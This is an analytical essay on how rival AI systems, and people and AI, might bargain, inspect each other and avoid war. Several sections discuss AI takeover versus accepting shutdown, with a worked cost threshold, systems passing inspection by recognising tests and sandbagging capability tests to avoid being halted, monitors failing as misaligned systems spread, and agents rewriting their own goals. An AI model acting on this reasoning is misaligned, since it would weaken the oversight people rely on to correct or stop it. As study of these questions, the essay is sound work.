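Today's AI systems are also much harder to read than tournament programs. Their behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned weights, and a developer may let outsiders question a model without showing them the weights. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others. The experiments used a simple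 two-choice game, so they are better evidence that transparency helps cooperation than of how much transparency rival AI systems would need.

The running example gives a rough figure for how reliable inspection must be. Suppose B secretly plans to fight if it loses the draw. If A doesn't find out, B has a 40 per cent chance of getting the prize peacefully and a 60 per cent chance of fighting for an expected 32, so its plan is worth 59.2. If A does find out, they go to war immediately and B expects 32. Honoring the draw is worth 40 to B, so B gains by cheating unless its chance of being caught is at least 71 per cent. For A, the threshold is 62 per cent. The weaker side needs closer inspection because it loses less when caught.

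A and B could look at training records as well as weights, to see what behaviour developers had rewarded. But Goldstein points out that AI systems learn their goals indirectly, and a goal that fits the designer's intentions in training may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A could also run a copy of B's system through thousands of simulated defeats. However, a system that recognised the test could concede every time and still fight after a real defeat.

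Saklakov (2026) warns in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that checking whether an AI system has a reason to fight may be computationally intractable, because the inspector has to work out the best plan in a very complicated world. Such results describe the worst case. A and B could make inspection easier by putting a short, readable program in charge of their weapons, so that neither had to understand the other's whole system. They would then have to ensure that no other system could build new weapons or replace the program. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the known weaknesses of this approach.

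Inspection can also give away military secrets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system could earn trust by committing to erase private information that others reveal to it. Copies that A and B send to inspect each other could make the same commitment, but B would still need to be sure that A's copy had no other way to send a message home.

### Building a successor together

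Instead of checking each other indefinitely, A and B could build a new system, give it their weapons and resources, and let it carry out the agreement. They would have to decide how much weight it gave to each of them. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights, such as 60 to 40, can leave both parties worse off by their own estimates when they disagree about the facts.

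In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second rule because each expects to get the whole cake.

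A policy for the successor is efficient if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, judged by each owner's own beliefs. Critch and Russell show that under every efficient policy, the successor starts with a weight for each owner and multiplies it by the probability that the owner gave to whatever the successor has since observed. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted total value, using each owner's beliefs to judge what the action is worth to that owner. If the owners have the same beliefs, the ratio between the weights never changes.

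Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A thinks a new kind of power plant has a 90 per cent chance of working, and B thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. Both value every unit of the prize equally, so the weighted total is highest when the owner with the larger weight gets everything.

| Result | A's new weight | B's new weight | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant works | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | A |
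| The plant fails | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | B |

Each owner thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting the whole prize, which is worth 100, so each expects 90. A split would have given them 60 and 40. Their expectations add up to 180, so one of them will get far less than it expects.

The successor has therefore turned a divisible prize into a bet over who controls all of it. If the plant fails, A has the same reason to fight as the loser of a draw. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the owners are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

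Owners who value each extra unit less than the one before would lose control more gradually. If every doubling of an owner's resources is worth the same to it, its efficient share of the prize equals its share of the total weight. Suppose that each year B assigns 80 per cent probability to what actually happens and A assigns it 50 per cent.

| Years | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
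| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

If the loser of a war kept a tenth of what survived, A would prefer war to any permanent share below about 30 per cent. A's share falls below that in the third year. The owners could prevent this by setting a minimum share, but at the start each would then expect less from the agreement.

The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. It also doesn't cover owners who keep some power after building the successor, a case Critch and Russell leave for future work. Such an owner could tamper with the successor's sensors, since what the successor observes determines who gets the prize.

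If the owners keep no power, the loser can't fight, and the agreement holds even though the loser regrets it. The handover is then the dangerous period, because whoever disarms first can't defend itself against the other. A and B could transfer their forces in many small steps, so that neither was ever much stronger than the other. They would also have to make sure that neither had secretly made the successor loyal to itself.

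Critch and Russell hope that systems designed for joint ownership will give rival countries an alternative to an arms race. If two countries can't agree on what a shared system should do, each may prefer to build its own, even though that would leave less time to make it safe.

### Letting AI systems enforce the terms

A third possibility is for A and B to remain separate and have AI systems enforce the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI agents could carry out commitments with very complicated conditions, which ordinary contracts often fail to cover. But an enforcer that nobody can stop might act on a mistake, and the same technology could make threats more credible.

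A draw requires an enforcer strong enough to impose a penalty of at least 48 on A or 32 on B, and an enforcer that strong might take the prize for itself or sell its help. If A lost the draw, it could offer the enforcer half the prize to change sides, which would leave A with 50 instead of nothing. *Conditional Recall* cites a similar problem in economics, where an auctioneer who can profit from private information might break the auction's rules. A and B therefore need an enforcer that does not want the prize, and to confirm that it doesn't, they would again have to inspect a system's goals.

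AI systems could use many enforcers that watch each other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned systems leave a tenth of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned systems and confiscate half of their resources, misaligned systems lose a quarter of their resources on average. This is more than the tenth they keep by leaving people nothing, so they die out.

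But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. Once 60 per cent of the population is misaligned, monitors catch only 20 per cent of offenders and the expected loss falls to a tenth. Beyond that point, misaligned systems take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. That would be hard if people could no longer understand what the systems were doing.

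AI systems that ignore the law could also undermine agreements between governments. *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of two leading nations that agree not to race to AGI and to split the economic gains. Each nation has less reason to believe the other if the other's AI agents would break the law when ordered to.

### What have language models done in experiments?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language-model agents will bargain as rivals over an indivisible prize, or accept losing a random draw. The closest work, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), examines how models and human subjects allocate indivisible goods, sometimes along with money, among several people. The models act as outside judges with nothing to gain, so their answers are weak evidence of what a losing party would do.

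Researchers have had language models write and analyse programs for open-source games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that the models in such studies were sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

Duclaux and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This suggests that AI agents will sometimes accept a loss to help their group. But those agents shared a goal, whereas the loser of a draw must give up the prize to a rival.

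A direct test would be simple to design. Two agents with conflicting goals could agree to a random draw, and the loser could then choose between conceding and fighting at known odds. But agents that conceded a few points in a game might still fight over something they valued more.

### Can people and AI systems make a deal?

People and AI systems could face the same problem as A and B, with less experience of each other. Goldstein expects them to disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought each other, and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. People might also assume that AI systems will always be obedient and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. In the running example they would then demand 80, while a system that put its chance at 60 per cent would demand 48.

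Even if the parties agreed on the odds, those odds could change quickly. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger through more computing power, more data and self-improvement, so people could not rely on them to keep today's bargain. Sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous. If power shifts gradually, the parties may be able to adjust the terms as they go.

A war would also be harder to limit. Enemies often stop at a border or spare civilians because each has something similar to protect, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So each side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

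Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, possibly Antarctica, so that both sides would have a visible border. He also proposes better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, more trade, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. A territory would give AI systems something to lose, but it might also give them a safe place to build strength. Limits on growth have the same commitment problem as an off-switch.

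People may find it just as hard to make AI systems believe them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems are badly placed to judge a promise, because people control so much of what the systems see. Developers regularly test models' behaviour in invented situations, so a model that receives a generous offer has good reason to suspect another test.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* recommends approaching misaligned systems while they are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Suppose a prize is worth 100, but a war would leave only 80 to the winner. Fighting is worth 8 to a system with a 10 per cent chance of winning, so a payment of just over 8 would be enough if it were sure of being paid. If it thought there was only a 25 per cent chance of payment, people would have to promise more than 32. If a stronger system had a 60 per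 cent chance of winning and the same doubts about payment, they would have to promise more than 192, almost twice the value of the prize.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes deals in which a system works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it later, after checking that it kept its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably. The check on spending protects the public, but it also gives people an excuse not to pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which depend less on trust. Such deals are easier to arrange for a confession or a piece of research than for a share of the future.

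Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that an AI company reserve a pair of text markers for statements it guarantees are honest. The company would train its models to recognise the markers, remove them from anything users typed, and allow only designated staff to use them. It would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log every quarter. The company would also keep the weights of every model it deployed, so that it could later compensate a model it had harmed.

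The policy allows two exceptions. Training texts may contain false statements between the markers, and the company may use false statements to test some models after telling them not to trust the markers. A model also has to believe the policy is real, even though the same company controls its training data. Forethought hopes years of public discussion would be hard to fake. Outside auditors with access to the logs could help, but the model would also have to trust what people told it about the auditors.

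### What if one side is far stronger?

Saklakov asks when an AI system would do better to seize control than to keep working under people who might shut it down. The system earns 1 in each period that it runs, and values each period at a fraction *γ* of the one before. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost and earns nothing in the first period, but can never be shut down. Takeover is worthwhile if the cost is below

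*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

If *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1 per cent, the system would give up to about 48.75 periods' earnings to be safe from shutdown.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, that the risk of shutdown never changes, and that the two sides can't bargain. Its results depend heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Takeover is worthwhile if it costs less than |
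|---|---|
| Saklakov's example | 48.75 |
| Takeover has a 75% chance of success | 24.0 |
| Takeover has a 50% chance of success | Never worthwhile |
| Shutdown risk falls to 0.1% per period | 8.0 |
| Shutdown risk falls to zero | Never worthwhile |
| People raise the system's earnings by half while it cooperates | 23.6 |

In the second and third rows, a failed takeover leaves the system with nothing. In the last row, the system must believe that people will keep paying.

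In Saklakov's game, people can only trust an AI system or shut it down. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system would lose nothing by taking over, because people would expect an attack and shut it down first. If people can also make a believable offer, they may be able to make takeover a loss for a system that would otherwise gain from it. They could promise not to shut the system down, but they would then lose their main protection if it later became dangerous.

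In Mohseni's model, a peaceful bargain could still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. Each side gets at least what it would get if talks failed, but for people this may be less than they had before. An AI system that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if they have enough leverage, which could come from supplying something the system needs or being able to harm its interests.

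Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the system would produce 30 per cent less without them, it can gain by giving them that share. If it would produce only 10 per cent less, it gains from the deal only if people can also destroy more than 10 per cent of its potential output. Once it needs nothing from them, they must be able to destroy more than 20 per cent. Enough leverage makes such a deal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a system with much more bargaining power could still push people below their old standard of living.

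Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, and that people's ability to harm them will not keep pace. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the model. Mohseni also argues that a system would eventually need almost perfect alignment to leave people enough, assuming there is no limit to the resources it would want. That assumption would not hold for a system that developers had successfully trained to be risk-averse and satisfied with modest wages. Mohseni also grants that the required alignment may stay well short of perfect if technology lets people live well on far fewer resources, and that people lose nothing if the system can achieve its goals without taking what they have.

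A binding promise could also keep people from halting AI development when both sides would gain from continuing. In Mohseni's two-period version, people can halt development after the first period, and they do so if they expect to be worse off in the second. If the system can commit in advance to giving them a share, they no longer have to give up the gains from continuing. But the system will offer good terms only while people can still stop it, so Mohseni recommends building the means of commitment before people lose that power.

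People would also need to know how much time they had left. If they plan to halt any system that passes a certain level of ability, a capable system has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt a system based on capability alone.

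## Can an agent make a stake indivisible on purpose?

AI systems could use the same abilities to commit to a fair division or to commit to refusing one. If system A can show system B that it has become unable to accept less than two thirds of a prize, B may hand over the two thirds to avoid a war. But making a stake indivisible in this way can lead to war if B does the same.

### Winning by giving up the power to yield

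The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "weakness is often strength" for a bargainer. He imagines a man bargaining over a house worth $20,000 to him. The man would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

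The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people. Instead of betting, he might act for a board of directors that has forbidden any higher price and can't meet again for months.

When both sides can bind themselves, timing matters. Schelling describes a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller bargain face to face, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by post, the buyer may sign a promise to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's promise to take no less than $19,000 is already on its way. Neither can change their offer after that, so there is no sale. A party known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no promise from the other side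 can deter it from making its own.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 piece, Schelling recalls continually seeing these ideas at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This is one practitioner's impression, and he admits in his original essay that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator used the tactic deliberately.

### Leaders who argue themselves into a corner

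Leaders can also lose the ability to compromise without intending to. *Uncommon Ground* (Goddard 2006) traces this to how they justify their claims to territory. They choose arguments that give them a political advantage, but an argument that appeals to some groups and not others can leave them unable to accept that the other side has any legitimate claim, so the two sides end up making incompatible demands.

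Goddard's case is Ulster, the northern province of Ireland. Irish nationalists wanted self-government for the whole island, while unionists, who were strongest in Ulster, wanted to stay under direct British rule. She argues that Ulster became indivisible because of the arguments politicians used to win support in the dispute over Ireland's right to rule itself, and that this was not inevitable. For example, a politician who has told voters that Ireland is one nation can't easily accept a border through it, and one who has called self-government a betrayal of loyal subjects would struggle to accept it even with safeguards.

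*Thinking Territory Politically*, a review essay that covers Goddard's later book on Northern Ireland and Jerusalem, reports her evidence that such positions can change. Northern Ireland has proved open to compromise, and Jerusalem was a divided city from 1948 to 1967. The Jerusalem example is weaker because armies drew that line. The review also criticizes Goddard for saying too little about where the boundaries lie. Letting the people of Northern Ireland decide its future takes for granted who belongs inside it, and some people see the division of 1921 as part of the problem.

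Goddard's politicians differ somewhat from Schelling's buyer. Most of them want to win an argument and do not foresee the trap, according to her summary, which is quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). The post also describes a case in which treating a place as indivisible helped keep the peace. During the war in Bosnia, the mayor of Tuzla encouraged residents to see themselves as citizens of one city, and the city avoided major ethnic clashes.

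### Why each side wants to be the only rigid one

Suppose that in the running example A and B can each make themselves rigid before they bargain. War is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, and avoiding it saves 20. If both sides are flexible, they share that saving equally and settle at 58 and 42. If only one side is rigid, it takes most of the saving and leaves the other 2 more than war would. If both are rigid, they fight.

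| | B stays flexible | B makes itself rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A 58, B 42 | A 50, B 50 |
| **A makes itself rigid** | A 66, B 34 | War: A 48, B 32 |

Either side gains 8 by being rigid if its rival is flexible, but loses 2 if its rival is rigid too. Each side therefore wants to be the only rigid one. If A becomes rigid first and B can see this, B does best to yield.

If neither can move first, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random and neither could do better by changing its odds. If B is rigid with probability *q*, A expects 66(1 − *q*) + 48*q* from rigidity and 58(1 − *q*) + 50*q* from flexibility. These are equal when *q* is 0.8. The same calculation for B shows that A is also rigid 80 per cent of the time, so the probability of war is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. A expects 51.6 and B expects 35.6, each only 3.6 more than it would get from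 certain war.

More modest demands would make war less likely. If a rigid side left its rival 5 more than war would, instead of 2, each side would be rigid half the time, and the chance of war would fall to 25 per cent. A more destructive war might not be any less likely. If war destroyed half the prize and a rigid side still left its rival a tenth of the saving, the chance of war would stay at 64 per cent, because a rigid side would have more to gain as well as more to lose.

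The parties may not play the mixed equilibrium, so these odds are not a forecast. If each thinks the other is less than 80 per cent likely to be rigid, both will make themselves rigid and war is certain.

### Sending a tougher negotiator

A party can get a similar advantage by letting someone else bargain for it. In Schelling's example, a driver who threatens to sue over an accident may not mean it, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in future cases. Economists call it strategic delegation when someone gains by choosing an agent whose preferences differ from their own.

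Suppose A appoints a negotiator who ignores the damage a war would do. He values war at 60 instead of 48, so he will accept nothing below 60. B will give up at most 68. If they split the difference, A gets 64 instead of 58. But if B appoints a similar negotiator, who values war at 40, the only split both will accept is 60 to 40. If either negotiator enjoyed fighting even slightly, there would be no deal.

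The appointment helps A only if B knows about it. If A keeps it secret, B will offer 58, expecting A to accept. The negotiator will refuse and go to war, and A will get 48. B must also believe that A can't overrule its negotiator. If B suspects that A has privately ordered him to settle in the end, it has reason to hold out.

### What changes when an agent can rewrite its goals?

People find it hard to prove that they cannot compromise. If A claims that it cannot compromise and B yields, B gets 34. If B holds out, it gets 42 if A was bluffing and 32 if A was telling the truth. So B should yield only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the claim is true. A politician's speech may not make B that sure, but an AI system might do so by rewriting its own goals and letting B inspect the result.

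Such a change would also be harder to undo by bargaining. Schelling's buyer would still have liked the house at $17,000, and his bet kept him from paying that only until someone bought out the third party he had bet with. A system that has come to see any share below 66 as worthless doesn't secretly want to settle for less, and there is no third party to buy out.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as a kind of commitment. Each agent in the model chooses a program, a procedure that sets what the agent will demand and what it will do if talks fail. The model divides the interaction at a time *T*, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before *T*, each agent can make commitments, prepare, or open and close channels for learning what the other has done. After *T*, the agents either reach a deal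 or lock in incompatible demands and follow their plans for failure.

Agents that can commit faster than they can verify each other's commitments face the same problem as people bargaining by post, because each may commit before learning that the other already has. Suppose A could rewrite itself in an hour, but B needed a day to verify the change. For most of that day, B could rewrite itself too, without knowing that A had already done so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on preventing such conflicts describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before seeing that the other has done the same. An agent might also deliberately stop receiving messages to show a rival that early demands can't influence it, but this is risky because the rival may do the same.

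DiGiovanni does not assume that agents will settle into an equilibrium or can edit their own goals precisely. An agent could partially commit itself by handing its bargaining to a successor. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because they might start from different assumptions or reason differently with limited computing power.

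The model assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that only two agents interact at a time, so it leaves out reputation. An agent that expected to bargain again might avoid becoming known for extortion, or might hold firm for the same reason as Schelling's insurer.

### Would an agent gamble with its own goals?

An agent that cares about its goals has reason to protect them from change. Schelling considers a buyer who likes a house because it is near his business. If he moved the business so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him, the seller would believe him, but he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. An AI system that gave up its old goals would have the same problem.

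A could avoid this by keeping its goal and changing only the smallest share it would accept. If B yielded, A would get 66 instead of 58, which serves its original goal better. But the new threshold could do harm later. Suppose another rival took 10 of A's 66. The altered A would see the remaining 56 as worthless and would stake all of it on a one-in-ten chance of getting back to 66. By its original goal, it would be giving up 56 for a gamble with an expected value of 6.6.

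The rewrite could also go wrong. Suppose a botched rewrite would make A waste everything it controlled, judged by its original goal. If A were sure that B would yield, and had no other resources, it would accept up to about a 12 per cent risk of this. If it already had other resources worth 900, the limit would fall to about 0.8 per cent.

This is a good reason to doubt that a wealthy system with poor control over its own training would take the risk. It applies less to governments and companies, because a government or company that trained a rigid system to negotiate for it would keep its own goals, although it might lose control of the negotiator.

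### Refusing to reward rigidity

Making oneself rigid helps only if the other side yields. If A knew that B never yielded to a rival that had made itself rigid for gain, A could expect 48 from rigidity and 58 from flexibility, so it would stay flexible. But some rivals are sincerely rigid, as people often are about sacred values. B loses 2 by fighting a sincere rival instead of yielding, and gains 8 by deterring a calculating one. If B can't tell them apart, it does better to refuse everyone when more than a fifth of its rigid rivals would otherwise be calculating.

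B could do less damage by yielding to a rigid A 55 per cent of the time. A would then expect 57.9 from rigidity, slightly less than it gets by staying flexible, and B would fight sincere rivals 45 per cent of the time instead of always. But both policies work only if A learns of them before it makes itself rigid.

Commitments that depend on what the other side commits to are more promising. A could promise to stay flexible if B does, and to become rigid otherwise. B would then get 42 by staying flexible and 32 by becoming rigid. If both made this promise and could read each other's code, neither would gain by breaking it. But they would first have to agree on what counts as flexible. If B thought that an equal split was the fair settlement, it might see A's claim to 58 as rigid.

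A promise to back down is easier to exploit. Suppose A demands 66 but will accept 50 if it finds that B is rigid. B then has a reason to become rigid, because it would then get 50 instead of 34. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents who foresee this may prefer commitments they can't revoke.

Agents could also make a clash less destructive. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader imagines two agents that each insist on 51 per cent, but respond to a clash by destroying a little of each other's share, which leaves each with 47 per cent. An agent that yielded would have kept 49, so it still has reason to yield. If two flexible agents would have split the prize equally, then in the mixed equilibrium each agent insists on 51 per cent a third of the time, and they clash one time in nine. The penalty must be large enough that a clash doesn't leave each side with more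 than 49 per cent, because then neither would ever yield.

When leaders' public statements are the obstacle, Schelling suggests that both sides agree to bargain in secret. Secrecy would help Goddard's politicians more than an AI system that had already changed its goals.

### Can rivals keep their demands but avoid the war?

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The parties do not have to agree on a fair division or on who would have won.

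*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send the army to demand the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both demand the desert, they go to war and each loses 3. If only one does, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 1.

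The countries can do better by giving their commissions new instructions:

1. Raise no army, and send only an unarmed leader to demand the desert.
2. Treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war.
3. Follow these instructions only if the other commission has the same ones.

The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should demand the desert as often as they did before. But when both demand it, each country actually gets 1 instead of losing 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it one time in 16. The new instructions therefore raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

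A and B could use the same idea by simulating a war instead of fighting one. A simulated war leaves the prize intact, so a clash is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If each is still rigid 80 per cent of the time, A can expect about 59.3 instead of 51.6, and B about 40.7 instead of 35.6. A system that has made itself unable to accept less than 66 can't agree to this afterwards, so its commitment has to include this exception from the start. The loser of the simulated war must also be bound to accept the result, like the loser of a draw.

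*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses the term "renegotiation" for programs that keep their original demands but switch to a better outcome if those demands are incompatible. The improvement may be modest. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. After renegotiation they still fight for control, but without the device.

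Agents that expect a clash to be harmless might demand more. If A and B knew that a clash would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, each would do best by always being rigid. That does no harm while both honour the simulation, but if one turned out not to be taking part, the two rigid sides would fight a real war. The Center therefore expects agents to join such schemes only if joining does not lead the other side to demand more.

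Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a way to keep clashes unattractive. In the running example, A and B would agree that after a clash they would keep the peace but give an outsider the 20 saved by not fighting. A would be left with 48 and B with 32, as if they had fought, so their reasons to avoid a clash would not change. They would sell the outsider the right to that 20 in advance. If the outsider thought a clash was 64 per cent likely, the right would be worth 12.8. Sharing that equally would bring A's expected total to 58 and B's to 42, the same as two flexible sides would have got.

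The outsider must have no influence over the bargaining, and the price should stay secret until the bargaining is over, so that it gives neither side a clue about the other's plans. The outsider also needs something to pay with, so if A and B were fighting over control of everything, there might be nobody able to buy the right.

Rivals may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an option to their desert example that lets one country annex the desert peacefully whenever both demand it. That country prefers this version, while the other prefers the original. A party can avoid the quarrel by accepting whichever improvement its rival proposes, since either is better than war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per side. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements available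 much more often, but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

Developers could rule out some of these remedies by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that bans an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what it really cares about. The Center suggests an exception for such cases. But the ban would also stop a system from changing its values to harden its demands, so developers would have to make the exception narrow enough to still prevent that.
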